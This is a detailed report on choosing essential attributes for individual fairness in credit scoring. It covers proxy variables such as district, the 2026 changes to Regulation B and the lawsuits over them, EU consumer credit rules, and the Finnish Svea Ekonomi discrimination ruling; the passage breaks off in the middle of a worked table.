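# Choosing the essential attributes for individual fairness in credit scoring, and dealing with proxy variables

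## What individual fairness asks of a lender

Credit scoring estimates, from a person's financial records, how likely that person is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and mortgage lenders use these estimates to accept or refuse applications and to set interest rates and credit limits. Individual fairness requires that applicants who are similar for the purpose of the decision receive similar decisions. Few people would object to this requirement, mostly because it doesn't define "similar". Two applicants may have the same income and the same record of paying bills but live in different districts, and whether they count as similar depends on whether the district matters to the decision.

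An essential attribute is a characteristic that must match, or nearly match, for two applicants to count as similar. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids or limits different treatment. Characteristics that are arguably essential but also reveal a protected attribute are hard to classify. For example, an applicant's district can reveal race in a segregated city. If an analyst counts district as essential, a lender can treat racial groups very differently and still pass a test of individual fairness.

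### How a lender builds and uses a score

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual way to build a credit score. Its figures are dated, but the method is still sound. The model builder collects a sample of past accounts, with information on what a lender could have known about each one at the outset and how it turned out. The outcome to predict, called the target, is usually default or repayment within a set period. For the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, the target was serious delinquency on any account over roughly the next 18 to 24 months. Most borrowers pay, so the hard part is finding enough who did not. A traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 bad accounts.

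The builder then turns the raw records into characteristics, such as the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using, often cut into ranges (below 50 percent, 50 to 90, above 90). A statistical procedure, typically logistic regression, assigns points to each range, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points. The points are based on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of good accounts to bad ones. Suppose 19 past borrowers with a certain total repaid for every one who defaulted. The odds are 19 to 1, their natural logarithm is about 2.9, and the estimated chance of default is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. The builder checks the model on accounts held back from the sample and rescales the scores to a more readable range, such as 300 to 850, without changing applicants' ranking. A typical model in 2007 kept eight to fifteen characteristics out of hundreds of candidates. FICO's maker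 attributed about 35 percent of its score's predictive accuracy to payment history and about 30 percent to existing debt.

What happens to an applicant depends on the lender as well as the score. Each lender sets its own cutoff, or the scores at which its interest rate changes, according to how much risk it wants to carry. A lender that accepts a 10 percent risk of default will approve an applicant with a 5 percent risk, while a more cautious lender may refuse or charge more. A person also has more than one score. *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains that the number varies with the model, the source of the data and even the day. US mortgage lenders now price loans on either FICO or its rival VantageScore 4.0. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reported that 37 percent of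 the September applications in the underwriting system of Fannie Mae, the mortgage finance company, included a VantageScore.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that lenders usually learn about repayment only from the people they accepted, so they train the model on those people and then use it on everyone who applies. The paper also notes that the model can give two applicants quite different probabilities of denial even when both fall on the same side of a cutoff. Anyone comparing how a lender treats two people therefore has to choose whether "treatment" means the decision to approve or deny, the price, or the estimated probability.

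### The definition and the distance it leaves open

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the definition that later work on individual fairness builds on. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2012, and many writers cite it by that year.) They begin with a distance, a number d(x, y) that records how unlike two applicants x and y are for the task at hand. They then look at M(x), the treatment of applicant x, which they express as a set of chances: an 80 percent chance of approval, say, and a 20 percent chance of refusal. A second measure, D, gives the difference between two treatments. The difference in treatment may not exceed the distance between the people. Many later papers, among them *FairExpand* (2025), write the condition with an explicit constant L:

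D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y), for every pair of applicants x and y.

Dwork and colleagues have no separate L because their d already includes the scale. The right-hand side is the tolerance, the largest difference in treatment allowed for a given distance.

Suppose L is 2 and two applicants are 0.05 apart. Their chances of approval may then differ by at most 0.10, so 80 and 72 percent are acceptable, but 80 and 65 percent are not. Applicants at distance zero must have the same chance of approval. For applicants 0.5 or more apart, the condition allows any difference, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

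A hard cutoff can treat two almost identical applicants as differently as possible. If the cutoff is 620, an applicant at 619 has no chance of a loan and an applicant at 620 is certain of one. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by defining fairness in terms of chances, which lets the lender randomise near the boundary. Few lenders would decide a mortgage at random, but an analyst can apply the same inequality to the estimated risk or the interest rate, which change gradually.

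"Fairness Through Awareness" does not supply d, the distance that measures how similar two applicants are, and calls justifying the availability of such a distance one of the most challenging parts of its framework. Ideally, the paper says, the distance would capture the truth about who resembles whom. Failing that, it would be the best approximation society can agree on, public and open to revision, and a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The paper mentions credit scores as a distance already in use. A lender's own score is a tempting but poor choice, because the lender would pass whenever it treated applicants with close scores alike, whatever went into the score. Researchers have since developed ways to build a distance from data and human judgement, but somebody still has to decide what it should contain.

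*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that people care about similarity in underlying qualities such as reliability or financial stability, but a lender sees only traces of these in a file. If the file distorts them more for one group than for another, two similar people from different groups can have very different files, and the inequality will permit the lender to treat them differently.

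### Equal rates for groups, equal treatment for individuals

Group fairness compares averages across protected groups. Its simplest version, statistical parity (also called demographic parity), requires a lender to accept the same share of applicants from each group. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a survey for the European Commission's research service, lists several other versions, including one that compares only applicants who share "legitimate" characteristics and others that compare how often the model is wrong about each group.

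A lender could approve equal proportions of two groups by choosing the safest applicants from one and picking at random from the other. The second group would then default more often, and the lender could cite those defaults as grounds for refusing its members later. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy, and statistical parity does not prevent it. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) proves that group fairness does not imply individual fairness, because a group's rate depends only on how many of its members succeed, not on how the lender distributes those successes among similar people.

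*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives an example in which six people, A to F, apply for a loan. D, E and F have the protected attribute, and B, C, E and F have the essential attribute, which might be a steady income.

| Applicant | Protected attribute | Essential attribute | First set of decisions | Second set of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | loan | refusal |
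| B | no | yes | loan | loan |
| C | no | yes | refusal | loan |
| D | yes | no | refusal | refusal |
| E | yes | yes | loan | loan |
| F | yes | yes | loan | loan |

In the first set of decisions, the lender accepts A, B, E and F. The approval rates are equal, at two in three for applicants with the protected attribute and for those without it. But B and C both have the essential attribute and only B gets the loan, while A and D both lack it and only A gets the loan. Seven pairs of applicants match on the essential attribute, and in four of those pairs the lender accepts one applicant and rejects the other. In the second set, the lender accepts B, C, E and F. The approval rate is still two in three for each group, and both applicants in every matching pair now get the same decision.

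The rule is a yes-or-no version of the inequality. As Mendez and Kampik (2025) state it in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, if two applicants have the same value of the essential attribute, either both receive the loan or neither does.

### What the rule lets through

Mendez and Kampik take the example no further. The variations that follow use the same six people and the same rule, but are not theirs.

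Suppose instead that the essential attribute is "lives in the favoured district", that only A, B and C live there, and that the lender accepts exactly those three. Any two applicants who match on this attribute receive the same decision, so the lender passes the individual fairness test. Yet it has refused everyone in the protected group without using the protected attribute.

If we restore the original essential attribute and the lender accepts only A and D, the two people who lack it, the decisions satisfy the rule again, because A and D are both accepted and B, C, E and F are all refused. The acceptance rates of the two groups are also equal, at one in three. The lender passes both tests despite refusing every qualified applicant and lending to both unqualified ones. Individual fairness in this form requires a lender to be consistent, but not to prefer qualified applicants.

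Mendez and Kampik describe an outcome in which D gets the loan and F does not as a violation of individual fairness, but here they seem to assume more than their formula supports. The formula compares only people who match on the essential attribute, which F has and D lacks. The ordinary intuition is surely that F should not lose out to D, but that requires a separate rule. Dwork and colleagues also deliberately leave open which of two differing people should be favoured. Their distance is the same in both directions, and they point out that one advertiser may want customers with poor credit and another customers with good credit, under a single distance. An ordinary lender favours B, C, E and F because it wants to be repaid, which their framework represents as a loss that the lender minimises within the fairness constraints.

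The district case is the more worrying of the two, because a lender could choose the district as the essential attribute while pursuing its commercial interest. "Fairness Through Awareness" proves that, if no two applicants are more than 1 apart and the constant L is 1, the largest gap in acceptance rates an individually fair rule can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move for their spread of essential attributes to match the other group's. Suppose applicants are 0 apart if they match on the essential attribute and 1 apart if they do not. In the original example, two-thirds of each group have the attribute, so the earthmover distance is zero and every individually fair set of decisions must give equal rates. With the district as the essential attribute, the distance is 1 and the gap can reach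 100 percentage points.

Most lending falls between those extremes. In another example from the same paper, a protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and the distance splits people into two clusters by something that tracks credit scores. Among 1,000 people, the lower cluster contains 90 of the 100 people in the protected group and 90 others, while the upper cluster contains the remaining 10 and 810 others. A lender advertises better loan terms to the upper cluster, so 90 percent of the majority and 10 percent of the protected group see them. Dwork and colleagues grant that this seems fair on one view, since people better able to repay get the more attractive offer. They also observe that a hostile lender could replace the lower cluster's advertisement with one meant to drive people away, and so lose 90 percent of the protected group but only 10 percent of everyone else. They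 responded with a variant that enforces equal rates across the groups and still requires similar treatment of similar people within each group, but relaxes that requirement between groups.

### Proxies inside the model and estimates outside it

The favoured district is a proxy, meaning a characteristic or combination of characteristics that stands in for a protected attribute. The historical example is redlining, in which lenders refused or restricted credit to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were people of colour or poor. Dwork and colleagues treat redlining as one form of "redundant encoding", and they warn that everyone involved may be unaware of the encoding. Months of online activity can reveal a person's group even after someone has deleted the field that names it.

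However, the term "proxy" would be useless if it covered every characteristic that reveals membership in a protected group. Kumar and colleagues consider a definition that covers anything with a statistical relation to a protected group, and find that the history of US credit law generally supports the use of such characteristics. This report uses "disputed attribute" for a characteristic that is arguably essential but may also be a proxy, because the term leaves that question open. Location is an example in mortgage lending, since it affects how much the lender could recover by selling the house and may also track race.

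Proxy capacity and proxy use both bear on the dispute. Proxy capacity is how well someone could infer a protected attribute from a characteristic, and statistical tests can measure it. In the six-person example, the district has complete proxy capacity because it identifies every applicant's group, while the original essential attribute has none because it is equally common in both groups. Proxy use is how much a model's output depends on a characteristic that has proxy capacity. A lender that keeps addresses only to send letters holds data with high proxy capacity but makes no proxy use of it.

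In law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means the unjustified unequal effects of a neutral rule on protected groups. Tolan matches these terms to direct and indirect discrimination in EU law. Neither is the same as a breach of individual fairness. If the lender accepts B and refuses C, it breaches individual fairness, but this is not evidence of discrimination against the protected group, because neither applicant belongs to it. If it accepts only A, B and C because of their district, it satisfies individual fairness but may still face a claim of disparate impact. That claim would depend on whether the lender had a good business reason for the rule and whether a less harmful alternative existed.

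Anyone checking for unequal effects has to know which applicants belong to which group, but lenders often haven't asked. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that US mortgage lenders had to record applicants' race and sex, while other lenders could ask about them only in voluntary tests of their own compliance. In some enforcement cases, the CFPB has worked around the missing data with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race or ethnicity from a person's surname and address. Such an estimate is called imputed group membership. It is easy to confuse with a proxy because it may use the same address that serves as a proxy in a lender's model. But a proxy in the model affects the lender's decision, whereas an auditor uses imputed group membership after that decision, so a mistake in it distorts the measured gap between groups without changing anyone's loan.

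## Stating the decision, the target and the characteristics the law rules out

Individual fairness compares applicants who are similar for a particular decision, so an analyst has to write that decision down before choosing any characteristics. Lenders make at least three decisions about an applicant, which are whether to approve the loan, how much to lend and what to charge. They often base all three on one score, which makes it easy to assume that the same characteristics matter to each.

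Two applicants each want to borrow $10,000 for a year. The lender pays 4 percent for its funds, estimates each applicant's chance of default at 5 percent and expects to recover 40 percent of the principal after a default. It breaks even on either loan at an interest rate of about 7.4 percent. The first applicant compares offers and will reject any rate above 8 percent, while the second applies to only one lender and would pay 12 percent. A lender that prices by willingness to pay can therefore charge the second applicant 4 points more, or about $400 over the year. If the price is supposed to reflect the risk of default, the two applicants are at distance zero and the $400 difference violates individual fairness. They differ only if the lender declares that it sets prices by willingness to pay. Few lenders would want to put that in writing, which is a good reason to require them to state which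 target they use.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) translates UK discrimination law into decision theory and separates a lender's prediction from its decision. The lender first estimates p(y|x), the probability of outcome y for an applicant with characteristics x. It then takes the action a with the highest expected utility, where u(y, a) is the value to the lender of taking action a if y happens. A protected attribute can affect either the estimate or the utility. If a lender estimates a 5 percent risk of default for both a man and a woman, but accepts men with a risk of up to 6 percent and women only up to 4 percent, the unequal treatment comes from the utility and can't be found by auditing the model alone.

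### Choosing a target, and the people for whom it is missing

The choice of target can also introduce unfairness. Lenders seldom record exactly what they care about, such as whether a borrower ever repays, so they train on a substitute, such as a missed payment in the first six months. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers with steady wages and 100 seasonal workers, and 8 in each group never repay. Ten of the wage earners and 20 of the seasonal workers miss an early payment, because the seasonal workers' money arrives late in the year. A model trained on missed payments will treat seasonal workers as twice as risky, although the two groups are equally likely to repay in the end. If seasonal workers belong mostly to one ethnic group, the target introduces a difference between ethnic groups before anyone has chosen an input. Sargeant and Magnusson propose checking whether the gap between the substitute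 and the true outcome is larger for one protected group than for another, among people with the same legitimate characteristics. If it is, the substitute may be discriminatory.

They also report that UK courts accept protecting loan repayment as a legitimate aim. That helps a lender whose target is default, but one that scores willingness to pay would have to defend a different aim.

Even with a good target, a lender can't observe the outcome for people who never got a loan. Suppose a lender approved 200 of 1,000 applicants from one district and 900 of 1,000 from another, and 5 percent of the borrowers in each district defaulted (10 people in the first and 45 in the second). Had the lender accepted everyone, the default rate in the second district would have been between 4.5 percent (if none of the 100 refused applicants defaulted) and 14.5 percent (if they all did). In the first district,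 it would have been between 1 and 81 percent. The true rates are surely well inside those ranges, but the lender can't determine them from its records. Loan officers may have accepted only the very safest people from the first district, in which case 5 percent understates the default rate for all its applicants, or they may have turned away hundreds of people who would have repaid.

A lender can learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but this leads to some extra defaults. A cheaper practice, reject inference, estimates the missing outcomes, but the estimates are only as good as the assumption behind them. Either way, the analyst should state which applicants the target covers and why the lender refused the rest.

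### What US law takes off the list

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to nearly all lending in the United States. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, receiving income from a public assistance programme, and having in good faith exercised rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act.

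Those last two characteristics apply to inputs that look purely financial. A lender may consider the size of an applicant's income and whether it will continue, but may not discount it because it comes from disability benefits. The lender also may not penalize an applicant for disputing an error in her credit report.

A separate rule applies to age. A lender with a statistically sound scoring system may award points for age as long as it does not penalise applicants aged 62 or over. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give these applicants at least as many points as the most favoured younger group, and more if the lender's own experience warrants it. Suppose a model gives 10 points to applicants under 25, 18 points to those aged 25 to 44 and 25 points to those aged 45 to 61. A 70-year-old must then get at least 25, even if the lender's data would support only 20.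 The rule does not protect younger applicants in this way, so a lender may treat a 23-year-old as less creditworthy than a 50-year-old with the same finances.

Deleting the forbidden fields leaves their proxies in the data. The law on unintended proxies changed in 2026. Regulation B had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977, under the "effects test". The official commentary gave the example of requiring a minimum income for an overdraft. This requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

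The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective since 21 July, deletes the effects test and states that the Act does not recognise it. A lender is still liable if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected attribute, because this counts as intentional discrimination (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Two lenders could therefore use the same district variable in the same model and refuse the same people, yet differ in their liability under ECOA, because one chose the variable to predict losses and the other chose it to keep out Black applicants.

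### The argument over the text, and the lawsuits

The Bureau argues from the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed attribute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Court found such wording in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Bureau finds no such wording in ECOA. It faults the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, for relying only on legislative history, chiefly a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

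Critics replied in comments on the proposal that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects, since the Supreme Court used the phrase when it first recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. The Bureau answers that the Court used "because of" in the same opinion with no apparent difference in meaning. The critics also pointed out that ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider whether a violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional.

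Some critics pointed to section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It has no wording about effects either, yet the Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau responds that the Court barely explained this holding and cited an older case in which the disputed clause was tied to a neighbouring clause about effects, which ECOA lacks. This response is reasonable, but it means that two lending provisions with very similar wording have opposite meanings on disparate impact.

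The Bureau worries that fear of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to take race and sex into account when they design their policies. Opponents said the Bureau gave no example of this, and that intent is hard to prove, especially when the decision comes from an automated model. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. According to the comments, the Ninth Circuit has held that it does, while the D.C. and Sixth Circuits have only assumed so.

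Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) lists their claims, including that the rule is arbitrary, violates the Act and exceeds the Bureau's authority. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. The plaintiffs' next brief is due on 22 December 2026 and the Bureau's last on 12 January 2027. The losing side will probably appeal.

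The plaintiffs may not get a ruling on the merits. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that, to have standing, an organisation must show that the rule directly interfered with its core activities, and that in 2018 a court dismissed an earlier case by the National Fair Housing Alliance for lack of standing. The consultancies may find standing easier to establish if they can show that they lost business.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents both groups, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

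Whatever happens in court, mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws allow such claims for other loans too. Unlike ECOA, the Fair Housing Act protects disability and familial status but not age or marital status, so a bank that offers both credit cards and mortgages needs two lists of protected attributes. A presidential order of April 2025 directs federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as they can, so these claims are now more likely to come from states and private plaintiffs.

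### European rules on inputs

European law gives less weight to the lender's intent. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that in the UK, direct discrimination requires no hostile motive and generally cannot be justified. It also covers the use of a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected attribute, such as a state pension age that differed for men and women. EU courts ask a related question, whether there is an "inextricable link" between the criterion and the attribute. A lender can, however, justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Age is again an exception, because UK law lets financial firms use it to price risk.

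The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It forbids discrimination against people legally resident in the EU based on nationality, place of residence or any ground in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, race, language, disability or age. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify the difference.

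The Directive also restricts the data a lender may use to assess creditworthiness. The lender must rely on relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use information from social networks or the special categories of data that EU privacy law protects, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The limits on using sex and age come from discrimination law, because they are not special categories. When a lender uses automated processing, the applicant can ask for a human review and an explanation of the assessment.

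A German government bill of 2024 would have gone further, barring credit scores from using a person's address, name, social network data or bank account payments. It was meant to replace a milder rule that forbade scores based solely on address data, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2025. Since each member state writes the Directive into its own law, a lender has to check the national statutes for further restrictions.

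The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine training data for bias, document the system and keep logs, and lenders will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

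### The Svea Ekonomi decision

A Finnish case from before these laws shows what can go wrong when a lender scores the data it happens to have. In July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who lived in a sparsely populated rural area and wanted to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give a reason, and then that it had relied on a statistical credit rating. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

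Svea Ekonomi assessed the applicant using its own records, a credit register and a score. Neither the records nor the register showed any missed payments, so the score decided the outcome. It was based on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. For each characteristic, the system looked up how common bad credit records were in the applicant's group and gave points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The company never asked about his income or financial situation. Sargeant and Magnusson note that detailed checks are difficult when someone wants credit for a single online purchase. This explains why the company took the shortcut but does not excuse it.

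The tribunal accepted that lenders exist to make a profit and that assessing creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it held that the assessment must concern the individual's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets. A lender may not base its decision solely on a model of how other people behave. The lender in this case should have considered factors such as the applicant's income, spending, debts, assets and type of employment.

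The tribunal then considered the four inputs. EU law already barred the use of sex as an actuarial factor in financial services. The tribunal found that scoring by language would in practice divide people along ethnic lines, with no acceptable justification. Age might be a legitimate factor in assessing young people, but it was not in this case. The company had offered no evidence that general data about an area showed whether an individual resident could repay. The table compares these findings with how ECOA treats the same inputs today.

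| Input | Finnish tribunal, 2018 | ECOA since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | unlawful | unlawful |
| Age | unjustified here, possibly legitimate for young applicants | lawful in a sound scoring system that does not penalise people aged 62 or over |
| Mother tongue | unjustified | not a listed attribute, but unlawful as a deliberate proxy for national origin |
| Place of residence | unjustified without evidence about repayment | not a listed attribute, but unlawful as a deliberate proxy for race |

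Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* records the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning direct discrimination on several grounds at once. On 21 March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable if the company continued. MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, reported that the company had six months to comply. The company said it would appeal but never did. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that, in a separate case, the Ombudsman ordered the company to explain the logic of the automated decision to the applicant.

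Svea Ekonomi's score would pass a test of individual fairness if the analyst accepted its four inputs as the essential attributes. Two Finnish-speaking men of the same age in the same village would get the same score, even if one had savings and a steady job and the other was deep in debt but had not yet missed a payment. The tribunal objected that these two men are not similar for the purpose of lending.

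The ruling's reasoning has a weakness, though, because every credit score, even one built on payment history, applies the experience of past borrowers to a new one. The ruling can't sensibly forbid that, so much depends on the word "solely" and on whether the inputs describe the applicant's own finances. AlgorithmWatch takes the ruling to mean that a lender may calculate a score without individual credit history, but may not refuse someone on that score alone.

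### What the lender has to record

A lender subject to several of these laws needs one file it can use to answer different legal questions. The file should begin with the decision, the target, the period over which the lender measures the target, and the applicants whose outcomes are known. Each input then needs an entry stating what it measures, why the lender adopted it, who approved it and when. Under ECOA the dispute is now about intent, so a reason recorded before anyone saw the results is much stronger evidence than one written after a complaint.

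For mortgages, and in states that allow disparate-impact claims, the entry also needs to include the input's effects on each protected group and the alternatives the lender tested. For European loans, it needs evidence that the input is relevant to the applicant's own ability to repay, and enough detail for an employee to explain and review a refusal. An entry for "district" that said only "improves prediction" might be enough for an American credit card, but it would have done little to help Svea Ekonomi.

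Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling applicants the outcome, and to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons or how to get them.

Data on group membership is difficult to handle because US lenders can seldom ask about race outside mortgages and the EU Directive keeps ethnic origin out of credit assessments. However, the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The lender should store any group data, including imputed membership, separately from the application file, and neither the scoring model nor the staff who decide on loans should have access to it.

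## Sorting the remaining characteristics into essential and disputed

After removing the inputs the law forbids, a lender may still have hundreds of characteristics, and its analyst has to decide which of them determine whether two applicants are similar. People defend a characteristic as essential on at least five grounds, though hardly any characteristic satisfies all of them: it predicts the target, it helps cause repayment, the applicant can control it, the data measure it equally well for everyone, or it describes the applicant rather than a group in which the lender has placed them.

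### Where the grounds disagree

Prediction is the easiest ground to check, because the lender can build the model with and without the characteristic and compare the errors. After the Apple Card launched in 2019, Goldman Sachs, the bank behind it, offered some applicants with little or no credit history another route to approval if they let it see their past purchases of Apple devices. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the purchases did not make its predictions more accurate, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). A characteristic must pass this test to be essential, but passing is not enough. Durand's credit formula of 1941, described in *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), gave women more points than men, but American lenders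 may no longer score sex, however well it predicts.

Causation is a stricter ground for treating a characteristic as essential. Income and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) pass, because they determine whether an applicant has money left for the instalment. Postcode mostly fails for an unsecured loan, since moving across a boundary doesn't change what someone can afford. Strictly, payment history fails too, because a late payment in 2024 does not cause another in 2026, though an unstable job or a disorganised household may cause both. Few lenders would give up payment history for that reason, since it is the largest contributor to a FICO score. Some characteristics that most people would exclude also pass, such as serious illness, which can cause default.

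A looser version requires only that the data have some logical connection to repayment. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Kiviat, who found that people generally consider such data fair to use. This version allows payment history again, but it depends on what seems logical to the person judging.

The argument for judging applicants on what they can control is that people should answer for what they do, and that a refused applicant should be able to improve. Payment history meets this criterion fairly well. Applicants can also pay down debts, but they can lengthen a credit history only by waiting, and a 40-year-old cannot change which school she attended at 18. Income is a problem for the criterion because a worker whose factory closes has little control over it, yet a lender that ignored the lost wages would be offering a loan the worker can't repay. Applicants also control some trivial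 behaviour. Kumar and colleagues mention reports that online lenders have used the speed at which applicants scroll through the terms of service.

The Finnish tribunal in the Svea Ekonomi case relied mainly on the last ground, that the characteristic should belong to the applicant. Postcode and school meet this standard poorly because they predict repayment largely through what neighbours and classmates have done. Every score applies other people's experience to a new applicant, so the analyst needs a way to tell which characteristics belong to the applicant. One check is whether other people's conduct alone could change the recorded value. If a lender rates schools by their graduates' default rates, an applicant's rating falls when former classmates miss payments, but her income and debts stay the same.

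Some people still defend using the school attended, because a recent graduate may have almost no credit record and the school may help predict future earnings. Upstart, an online lender, used educational data, and in 2017 the CFPB gave it a letter stating that the Bureau did not intend to take enforcement action. Several Democratic senators objected that the data could lead to discrimination against minorities. Advocacy groups added that the Bureau had not tried to replicate the company's own fair lending analysis. Upstart could argue that the data improved prediction, but its critics were concerned with the effects on groups, so better evidence of accuracy would not have settled the dispute.

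### The distance between reliability and a credit file

The remaining ground is equal measurement, which means that a characteristic should measure reliability in the same way for everyone. A lender has to judge reliability from a file, and a characteristic that predicts well on average can still take different values for equally reliable people.

Suppose two people each take out ten small loans, repay nine and fail to repay one. The first borrows from banks that report every outcome, so her file shows one failure in ten. The second uses payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans due on the next payday. According to the New York regulator, these lenders typically do not report repaid loans, but unpaid ones frequently appear in credit files. The second borrower's file may therefore show one loan and one failure. The borrowers are equally reliable, but any distance an analyst calculates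 from their files will put them far apart. The regulator also notes that people with limited access to mainstream banks tend to belong to communities of colour, so this error affects some racial groups more than others.

Even a complete record can mean different things for different people. Kumar and colleagues repeat a hypothetical example from car insurance, in which reckless drivers choose red cars because they look flashy, while Asian drivers choose them because red is a lucky colour. An insurer that charged extra for red cars would overcharge careful Asian drivers. More data on car colour wouldn't help unless the insurer also learned why people chose it.

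Length of credit history has a similar problem. A short history may mean that the applicant is young, has recently immigrated or could not get credit in the past, and the file often doesn't show which. CFPB research found that Black and Hispanic consumers were more likely than white or Asian consumers to have no credit record or one too thin to score. Payment history comes from the same file, but it records what the borrower did or failed to do, while a short history mostly reflects a lack of records. Length of history therefore has a weaker claim to be essential.

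How far to trust the file depends on whether one thinks groups differ in the quality it is meant to measure. Regulators have accepted credit scores even though average scores differ across racial groups, which makes sense if the scores reflect real differences in something like financial stability. Such differences are plausible, since past discrimination can leave a family with less money to fall back on. They are much less plausible for trustworthiness or intelligence. If a lender's measure of trustworthiness differs sharply between ethnic groups, a bad measure is the more likely explanation. Kumar and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny of data that try to capture such traits.

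Better data can sometimes narrow the gap. According to Kumar and colleagues, the research organisation FinRegLab found that records of money entering and leaving bank accounts helped predict loan performance in every demographic group it studied. Such records could show that the payday borrower had repaid nine loans.

### Attributes that explain a difference between groups

Earlier researchers studied which characteristics could justify a difference between groups. In a well-known case, a university's admissions appeared to favour men. Qureshi et al. (2016) recount that women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments, and that a closer analysis found a small bias in favour of women. The department is an explanatory attribute because it correlates with the protected attribute and accounts for a difference in outcomes.

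Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) applied the idea to automated decisions in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. They separate the part of a gap that an explanatory attribute accounts for from the rest, and seek to remove only the rest. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, warn that forcing equal treatment can otherwise cause reverse discrimination. If an employer hires more men because more of the male applicants have higher education, for example, equal hiring rates would disadvantage the men. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the formula for the explained part:

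explained gap = sum over each value e of [P(e | group 1) − P(e | group 2)] × P*(e)

P(e | group) is the share of a group with value e. P*(e) is the approval rate at that value, averaged over the two groups.

Suppose a lender approves 160 of 200 applicants from a majority group and 110 of 200 from a minority group. The approval rates are 80 and 55 percent, a gap of 25 percentage points. The table sorts these 400 applicants in two ways.

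| Sorted by | Value | Majority approved | Minority approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | none | 144 of 160 | 80 of 100 |
| Late payments | some | 16 of 40 | 30 of 100 |
| District | north | 153 of 180 | 68 of 80 |
| District | south | 7 of 20 | 42 of 120 |

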